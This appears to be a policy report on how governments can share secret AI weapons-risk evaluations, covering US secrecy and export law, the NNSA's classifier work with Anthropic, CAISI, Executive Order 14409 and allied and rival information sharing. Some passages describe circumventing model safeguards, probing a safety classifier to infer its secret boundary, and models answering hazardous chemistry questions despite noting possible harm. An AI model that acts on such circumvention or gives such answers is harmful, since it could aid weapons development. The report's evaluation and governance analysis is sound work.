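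| 144(b) | A military partner, or a regional defence organisation to which the US belongs | Defence plans, training, judging enemies' nuclear capabilities, compatible delivery systems | Possible for an ally, if the test counts as judging enemies' capabilities |
| 144(c) | A military partner that has already made substantial progress on atomic weapons | Improving that partner's weapons; military reactors | Poor |
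| 144(d) | Another nation | Accounting for weapons and materials, verifying a treaty, common classification standards | Good, once there is a treaty to verify |

Each route also needs an "agreement for cooperation" under section 123. The President must find in writing that the cooperation will promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk. The recipient must promise not to pass the data on without American consent. For the three routes that can carry weapons data, the agreement then goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, during which Congress can block it by joint resolution. Developers release new models too often to repeat this process for each one, so the parties would need one standing agreement for a whole class of tests.

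Moving the data to a lower category does not avoid the procedure. The Energy and Defense Departments can move some military information out of the Restricted Data category and into one called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, and it can go to another country only under 144(b) or 144(d). Full declassification would remove these restrictions, but it would also let anyone read the test.

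The closest existing arrangement is with Britain. On 2 July 1958, Congress changed the law to allow exchanges of weapons data, and the United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. They have exchanged warhead design information under it ever since, and in 2024 they made permanent the parts that had needed regular renewal. But the agreement serves particular defence purposes, and testing a commercial chatbot is not obviously one of them. Lawyers might argue that the test qualifies as a way of judging what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons. A test author should get that interpretation in writing before sending anything to Britain.

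None of the four routes permits sharing with a worldwide organisation. NATO could receive data for defence purposes because it is a regional defence organisation, but a global AI agency could not. Without an amendment to the Act, only a new treaty or an international agreement approved by Congress could change this, since either would override conflicting parts of the Act. An AI treaty could therefore authorise an agency to receive Restricted Data if its drafters included that provision and the Senate consented, but a joint statement after a summit could not.

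Surprisingly, a President could lawfully share Restricted Data even with a rival such as China, if this was necessary to verify a treaty and served the security of both countries. Congress added the relevant provision, 144(d), in 1994, when the United States was working with Russia on nuclear reductions, and it does not require the other nation to be an ally. The text does not limit "a treaty" to nuclear treaties, though the neighbouring purposes are all nuclear and a court might read the phrase narrowly. The political obstacles are much greater than the legal ones, and it is hard to imagine Congress letting the 60 days pass without objecting.

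### Export controls on unclassified material

Most biology and chemistry questions are not classified, but export law may still cover them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of American rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information on how to produce certain dangerous viruses and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use. Separate Energy Department rules, known as Part 810, cover unclassified know-how about nuclear reactors and enrichment.

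Under the deemed-export rule in both the EAR and ITAR, showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American who shows a controlled test question to a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada. The rule does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign.

The EAR exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. ITAR has similar exclusions for information in the public domain and for general scientific principles. These exemptions are a poor fit for secret tests, because a question loses much of its value once it is public, and a researcher who agrees to keep results confidential for security reasons generally cannot claim the fundamental-research exemption. A proxy test built entirely from published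 facts is much easier to share than the test it stands in for. Its author still has to check the answers for controlled information, because, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, a model trained only on public data may combine it into something new that may be controlled.

The EAR are more flexible than ITAR about controlled information. Exporters can send some biological technology without a licence to countries in the Australia Group, a 43-member association that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The group includes Britain but not China. Another exception covers foreign agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. Its conditions are narrow, but an international body might be able to use it to obtain unclassified biological material. The Atomic Energy Act offers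 no such option for nuclear secrets.

ITAR requires permission for almost any disclosure to a foreigner, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents. A first licence under either set of rules can take a month or more. Both departments can issue licences that cover repeated transfers to named people over several years. These would suit a permanent group of foreign evaluators better than a separate application for each model.

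Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these rules weaken the tests meant to prevent biological weapons. Many leading experts are foreign, and developers try to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can wait for a licence, use only Americans, or risk a penalty. Another rule forbids Americans to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" biological weapons development anywhere in the world. An American who persuades a model to describe such work to test its abilities should not be breaking this rule, but the government had not said so clearly.

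The legal argument is strong, but there is little evidence of actual harm. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name an evaluation that a company abandoned for lack of a licence. Their best evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI called export controls a "roadblock" to safety testing and asked for a general authorisation. They also point out that the rules give companies a reason to test before release, because a developer may be responsible for an export if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users.

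They asked the two departments for clear guidance and a narrow exemption for genuine evaluations. The export-control changes that lawyers noticed in 2026 concerned the models themselves. In a mid-2026 review, the law firm Paul, Weiss described a patchwork that included Commerce Department export directives based on national security, with no overarching federal regulations. Foreign evaluators may therefore need permission to use the model as well as to see the questions. The test's author should allow time for licences unless the departments have issued an exemption that clearly covers the test.

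### Treaties and other countries' secrecy laws

Treaties impose duties that an American licence cannot remove. Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and China are recognised nuclear powers, so this promise does not stop the United States from showing either of them a test question about nuclear weapons. An international agency is a harder case, because its staff would come mostly from countries without nuclear weapons.

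The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help any state or international organisation make biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits. An evaluation meant to prevent people from getting weapons is probably not assistance under either treaty, and both allow defensive work. But neither explicitly exempts AI tests. A state that sends an answer key abroad should record why the recipient needs it and how the recipient will protect it, in case another member later asks.

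Foreign evaluators are also subject to their own countries' laws. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose certain defence and intelligence information without authority, usually if the disclosure is damaging. Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who discloses protected information for a foreign power can go to prison for life if they know, or should know, that their purpose is prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests. British evaluators may therefore need their own government's permission to share official information during an American test, even if American law lets them see every question.

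Chinese law is broader. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, has three levels of secrecy and covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence. Under the criminal law, people who illegally provide state secrets or intelligence to foreigners face up to life imprisonment and, in the gravest cases, death. Chinese evaluators may therefore be unable to explain why they think a question is wrong if the explanation draws on secret work. The 2017 National Intelligence Law also obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so other governments will doubt that Chinese evaluators can keep a promise of confidentiality if Beijing demands the information.

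### Four questions and three evaluators

Suppose an American testing company employs three evaluators in San Francisco. One is an American cleared for Restricted Data. The other two are a British citizen and a Chinese citizen, neither of whom is a permanent resident of the United States. The company has four test questions. In this example, the Commerce Department controls a dangerous yeast, the State Department controls a version modified for military use, and the croissant still stands for an atomic weapon.

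| Question about | American | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puff pastry, from a published cookbook | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| An unpublished way to grow the yeast (EAR) | Lawful | Probably lawful without a licence | Needs a Commerce Department licence |
| An unpublished way to modify it for military use (ITAR) | Lawful | Needs State Department permission | Barred in practice, because US policy is to refuse |
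| The design of the croissant (Restricted Data) | Lawful if the job requires it | Barred, unless the two governments arrange it under the 1958 agreement | Barred, unless the two governments conclude a new agreement under 144(d) |

Being British does not entitle the second evaluator to see the croissant design. The 1958 agreement lets governments exchange information, but a private company cannot use it by itself. If the company wants British experts to judge that question, it will probably have to hand the work to the American government.

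The model's answers need the same check as the questions. If the Chinese evaluator asks about puff pastry and the model replies with the unpublished way to grow the yeast, the company may have exported that method to China without a licence. The company can reduce this risk by having the cleared American run the test in a secure facility and pass on only the answers that officials have checked. The Chinese evaluator can then read every question about puff pastry, but she has to trust an American about which answers were withheld.

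## Running the test inside one government

The cleared American in that example would work on government computers that may hold both the secret questions and the model. The best-documented tests of this kind are American. Most of their results are secret, but officials and companies have described the procedure in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

### From the developer's servers to a secure facility

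The developer first supplies the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British testers received versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked.

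The model then has to move to machines that may lawfully hold the questions. For a top secret test, that normally means a cloud with no connection to the public internet. This keeps the questions from the developer, but the developer has to trust the government with the model's weights. When President Biden ordered agencies in 2024 to prepare for such transfers, someone who posted the memorandum on the forum LessWrong predicted that at least one agency would secretly keep a copy of a model. That was a guess, but a developer would find it hard to check whether an agency had kept one.

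Once the model is running, cleared experts test it with benchmark questions, red-teaming, or both. They grade the answers in the same facility, because a graded answer can reveal as much as the answer key.

Very little then goes back to the developer. An official has to decide what the company's staff may see, which could be a general verdict, some advice on safeguards or nothing. Feedback is much easier when the test concerns the safeguards themselves, because testers can explain a weakness in a filter without revealing how to build a weapon. Anthropic had daily contact with the American and British testers at critical times and redesigned part of its defences after one finding.

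### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public that November. NNSA staff tested whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. It believed Claude was the first frontier model to run in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to last until February 2025, long enough to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

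Anthropic did not disclose the findings publicly, citing their sensitivity, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public therefore knows which models the NNSA tested and roughly when, but not whether either contained dangerous information.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA produced something more useful, a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff. If croissants were the weapon, the list might classify questions about how to keep butter in separate layers as worrying and questions about where to buy breakfast as harmless. The NNSA would not need to explain why the layers matter or what temperature they need.

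Anthropic turned the list into the classifier that Khlaaf later criticised. In a preliminary test in 2025, it caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These three figures also show how much of the test set was dangerous. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed dangerous prompt. The misses made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been dangerous. The share in real traffic is far lower, since hardly anyone who mentions nuclear physics to a chatbot wants to build a bomb.

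The difference matters most for false alarms. Anthropic used "hundreds" of prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Suppose the rate is 1%, and that 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the others, so roughly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. (Apart from Anthropic's detection rate, the numbers in this example are invented.)

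The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real Claude traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool cleared by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but did not publish a detection rate for real conversations. That rate would be hard to calculate without knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier had missed.

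### Checking the work with invented questions

Each side had information it could not give the other. The NNSA had classified knowledge about weapons, and Anthropic had its users' private conversations. Checking the classifier by running it on real conversations and having nuclear experts mark the results would have exposed the users.

They used invented conversations instead. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, each with an expected label of harmful or harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This let them test the classifier without showing real users' messages to the experts or classified documents to Anthropic's staff.

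Through the exchange, Anthropic learned whether its classifier flagged roughly what the NNSA wanted it to flag, and the NNSA learned that Anthropic had understood the list of indicators. Neither could check all of the other's work. Anthropic had to trust that the indicators reflected real dangers, and the NNSA had to trust that invented prompts resembled what people type.

Two governments could borrow this method, but they would have to limit it, because each label an expert corrects reveals a little about where the secret boundary lies. A friendly company that sends a few hundred prompts will probably not learn much. A rival intelligence service with no limit on prompts would choose each one to test a theory, and after enough rounds it could work out fairly accurately what the experts consider dangerous.

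The method also checks a filter, which is easier than measuring a model's ability. An expert can label a question as dangerous just by recognising the subject, but has to use the secret itself to judge whether a model's answer is correct. Invented data cannot replace the secret for that purpose.

### Who tests what in Washington

The NNSA's work on Claude began six months before the White House formally ordered such tests in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would lead voluntary unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own areas.

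The nuclear part was the most detailed. The memorandum gave the Energy Department 120 days to start building a capability for "rapid systematic testing", mainly through the NNSA. The department was to provide facilities for Restricted Data and classified threat information, create and update automated tests, and build an interface for human red-teamers. It also had to find technical and legal ways to move models in quickly, including companies' private ones. For biology, the department had 270 days to create a pilot programme that could provide facilities and expertise for classified tests, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024).

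In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text does not order tests of models with Restricted Data. It calls for an "AI test range" for national security uses, joint red-teaming with willing companies, and standard test methods at suitable classification levels. It is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work, but it also provides for a classified annex that could contain more about weapons tests. Rescinding the old memorandum did not forbid the Energy Department to test models, but a foreign government can no longer point to a published order requiring those tests.

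CAISI also draws on secret expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. Specialists from across the government take part in tests and give feedback, giving a small civilian office access to experts in fields such as nuclear physics and code-breaking. The taskforce dates from November 2024, and its first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and several of its national laboratories.

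On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not say how many used classified material.

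### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after that announcement, and gave the leading role to other agencies. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmarking process. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The NSA director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

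The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help officials choose those partners. The access comes with protections for the company's confidential information and against theft by insiders. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement.

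The thirty days in the order is a maximum, so a company could offer only two. Because the threshold is classified, a company may have to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The order concerns only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking, however capable it was in other areas.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target. A spy who broke into it might get details of several leading models at once and learn what concerns the government.

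### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, though CAISI could still test models internally. Unnamed sources in the story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down the May announcement, but its removal does not mean the agreements themselves had lapsed.

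Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was necessary but argued that open findings help other researchers and companies. He pointed out that CAISI's public reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

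The White House did not publish the finished framework for companies either. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed it in Washington on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Governments allied with the United States were also waiting to see it.

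The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wondered whether the mostly blank pages were the policy. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but around the start of November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

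CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, found that the center had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

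In October the centre published voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 28 October Scale AI announced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre (described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got around half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

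DualChem suggests that the centre can still help produce public results on weapons-related subjects. Scale kept the questions private but described the subject areas and general scores. However, the announcement came from Scale, and the centre's own assessments of models remained unpublished.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more. It is a civilian body inside the science ministry, but it works closely with the intelligence and defence agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the institute's partners included the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and that GCHQ's former chief AI officer had become the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and, depending on the estimate, six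 to eight times its budget.

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, show how a government can report on hazardous questions without revealing them. It tested five models on several hundred private questions about chemistry and biology, and compared their answers with those of experts. It identified the models only by colours, but more recently it has named them. In April 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest model it had tested on individual hacking tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted that the institute also reported that its experts took six hours to find a general way round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

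That last detail would matter a great deal under a treaty, because a result describes one version of a model on one date and the company may release a different version. The British institute has the expertise to notice the difference and is free to report it publicly, but it depends on the developer for access.

The European Union's AI regulator has legal powers but access to fewer weapons secrets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks themselves, and the accompanying code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and cyberattacks among them. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it. But national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and France is the only one with nuclear weapons. To test a model for nuclear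 risks as the NNSA does, the AI Office would have to depend on French experts, who are bound by French secrecy laws.

China requires companies to assess the security of public AI services and register them with the internet regulator, though the rules have mostly concerned forbidden content. Chinese researchers also test models for weapons-related risks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published assessments that cover biology, chemistry and hacking. In 2025, several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. If the Chinese government runs classified weapons tests on its companies' models, it does not appear to have described them in public. American officials would therefore have even less information about any such tests than Chinese officials have about the NSA's.

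### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Publishing a hacking test that uses an unknown flaw in common software would ruin the test and could let attackers exploit the flaw. Publishing the answers to questions about nuclear weapons would also ruin the test and could spread dangerous information. A company is also more likely to hand over an unreleased model if it knows that the results will not become public immediately.

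The threshold is a harder case. Keeping it secret makes it more difficult for companies to game, but also stops them from planning. Companies told the administration they wanted to know early whether a model was likely to be covered. The order allows officials to give them a rough idea in private meetings, but smaller companies may not be invited.

The case for hiding the framework is much weaker, because it consists of procedures. A rival would learn little about weapons from the rules for handling a company's data or choosing its partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argued that this kind of secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes, because only a few powerful people know the criteria and the reasons.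 The official's remark about broadcasting was not a reason to hide the framework, though the administration may have reasons it has not given.

Other critics accept a secret test but want someone else to check it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the independent assessment. The centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

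The proposal makes sense for Americans, since a second group of experts could find a badly written question without making it public. It would do less to persuade a foreign government. The centres Liu names work under contract to the US Defense Department, and an official in Beijing would have no particular reason to trust them more than he trusts the NSA.

### What another state can learn today

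A foreign official who wants to judge these tests has to rely on whatever the tester or the developer chooses to release.

| Question | NNSA's first tests of Claude | US classified cyber benchmark | UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Officials and developers choose whether to say | GPT-5.5, but not the final safeguards |
| What kind of task? | Misuse of nuclear knowledge | Advanced cyber abilities | Hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack |
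| What counts as dangerous? | Secret | Secret | No pass mark announced |
| What was the result? | Secret | Shared "as appropriate" | Main findings published |

The British results are the most informative, but even they leave out the test questions. A foreign government can compare them with its own tests of the same model because GPT-5.5 is publicly available, though with safeguards that the British testers may not have faced. It cannot do this with an unreleased model, or with a nuclear test that its own experts are not legally allowed to see.

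Foreign officials can also watch what the American government does after a secret test, but a restriction on a model may reflect a political dispute in Washington more than an alarmingly high score. In June 2026 the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members.

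Company auditors may become another source. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published commitments include a review by a committee of each company's board, but they do not require anyone to send the auditors' findings to a foreign government.

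## Deciding what to share with allies and rivals

After a government runs a secret test, other governments may ask it for eight things: an outline of the method, a list of the subjects covered, some sample questions, the full set of questions, the answer key, the pass mark, the score and the model's transcripts. Classifying all eight together is simple, but it keeps even the harmless items from foreign officials. It is better to decide separately whether each item can go to everyone, only to allies, or to nobody.

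In a hypothetical case, Britain's AI Security Institute has written 200 questions about growing the dangerous yeast from the export-control example. A model counts as dangerous if it answers more than 60% correctly. A British company lets the institute test a model before releasing it, and the model gets 132 questions right, or 66%. None of the material is classified, though export law may still apply to it.

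### Two published schemes

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the British and American AI safety institutes should decide what to share with their network of similar bodies in other countries. The institutes would check whether each item contains a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If neither is true, the item is a "No Brainer" and they should share it with the network by default. If either is true, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep back for now or give only to a particular ally. Less certain items fall into a "Gray Area", where the institutes decide case by case.

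The Frontier Model Forum sorts information into three tiers (public, trusted networks and private), mainly by how much harm it could do. For several items, the tier depends on the test results. For example, testers should normally name the model, but if the results would help someone significantly increase biological risks, they should name it only if it is already public. Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

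| Item from the yeast test | Thurnherr | Frontier Model Forum | Sensible recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the method | No Brainer | Public | Everyone |
| List of subjects | No Brainer | Public, in broad terms | Everyone, in broad terms |
| Sample questions | Gray Area | Public, without hazardous details | Everyone, if harmless |
| Full questions | Gray Area or High Trust | Private, occasionally trusted networks | One or two close allies |
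| Answer key | Gray Area or High Trust | Private, occasionally trusted networks | An ally that helps with the marking |
| Pass mark | Not listed | Not listed | Every party to the agreement |
| Score | High Trust before release, Gray Area afterwards | Public, unless the result is alarming | Allies, with a simpler result for everyone else |
| Transcripts | Not listed, probably High Trust | Private if they expose a weakness | The developer, once officials have checked them |

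Some of these entries required interpretation, because neither scheme lists exactly these eight items. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods, including the tasks, in her Gray Area. But a leak of the yeast questions would clearly endanger security, so they count as High Trust under her second question.

Neither scheme covers the threshold score, perhaps because neither was written for a treaty. A government can keep its own threshold secret, as the United States does for cyber abilities, but states that negotiate a threshold together will all know it. Someone who has not seen the questions would learn almost nothing about yeast from a threshold of 60%. The main drawback is that a developer who knows the threshold can aim to score just below it, at 59%.

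The schemes differ most on when to share the score. The Forum would generally publish it, whereas Thurnherr would not show it even to the network before the company releases the model. She worries that valuable information could reach the company's competitors or the country's rivals, and that companies would then stop cooperating with the institutes. Under an agreement, though, other states need the result before release, while it can still affect what happens. Reporting only whether the model is above or below the threshold might satisfy both sides, because it would give competitors much less useful information than a full report.

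Neither scheme helps much in dealing with rivals, because Thurnherr had in mind a network of mostly friendly governments, and the Forum's middle tier is for people its members already trust.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

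Giving China the yeast questions would expose sensitive information, and giving it Britain's elicitation techniques would help its developers catch up. Joint work on testing software would create an opportunity for sabotage, but the British institute has published the code of its testing platform, Inspect, so a Chinese laboratory can read it and run its own copy instead. A written procedure, such as a rule that every model gets the same number of attempts at each question, poses little risk of any of the four kinds, which is why Bucknall and colleagues favour shared protocols.

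The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. A test procedure is similar in that respect. But the United States benefited if the Soviet Union merely installed the devices, whereas a state that shares a test procedure also wants to know that its rival followed it and reported the result honestly.

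### What governments have tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. It ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

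| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts, several languages | Mostly lessons for later joint tests |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic marking needed human checks |
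| July 2025 | Several open and closed models, working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

The published accounts of these exercises mention no classified material and no questions about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The third exercise came closest because it tested hacking, a weapons-related ability, but it used tasks from public benchmarks. The testers were also more interested in their methods than in what the models could do.

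It was reasonable to start with public questions, because if laboratories in Singapore and London get different scores from the same model on those, nobody should rely on their scores from secret questions. But the exercises provide no evidence that a dozen governments can handle hazardous questions together.

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Both tests covered biology and hacking, and the institutes published summaries of their findings. This fits Thurnherr's advice to keep early access and early results for particular allies, though the American side may now share less publicly because the White House has told its testing centre to stop publishing.

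### The US-China dialogue

During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI to exchange views on its risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry regards a session held during trade talks that month as the first meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the US administration plans "inaugural" talks in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, dates the November round to the 27th and says Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handle the trade talks, will lead the dialogue.

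By the last week of November, the dialogue had produced little that a test author could use. The two countries announced the incident channel without specifying which incidents it would cover or what information each side would provide, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Even the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

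Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing, so the topic is on the agenda at least for the Americans. These practices would presumably be the method and the broad subjects, the first two rows of the yeast table. Neither government had announced any exchange of questions or results. Bessent has also suggested that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, a danger that gives both governments a reason to cooperate.

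The incident channel could be useful practice for agreeing on a test's pass mark. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that each government will first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two will then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Agreeing on that threshold is a smaller problem than agreeing on a pass mark, and it requires no weapons secrets. Thurnherr counts definitions of AI incidents among her No Brainers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, however, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

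### When the result is sensitive

A score can help an attacker even though it contains no instructions for growing yeast. Suppose the institute publishes results by topic, showing that the model answered 72 of 80 questions about feeding the yeast (90%), 51 of 60 about keeping it alive (85%) and 9 of 60 about drying it (15%). An amateur would then know to trust the model on the first two steps and to find a human expert for the third, and a hostile developer would know what to add to its training data.

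Thurnherr warns that leaked results can direct competitors and malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. She adds that an estimate of how a model could be misused may give someone a reason to break in and get access to it. The company that built the model needs the results broken down by topic to improve its safeguards, but other governments can usually manage with the total.

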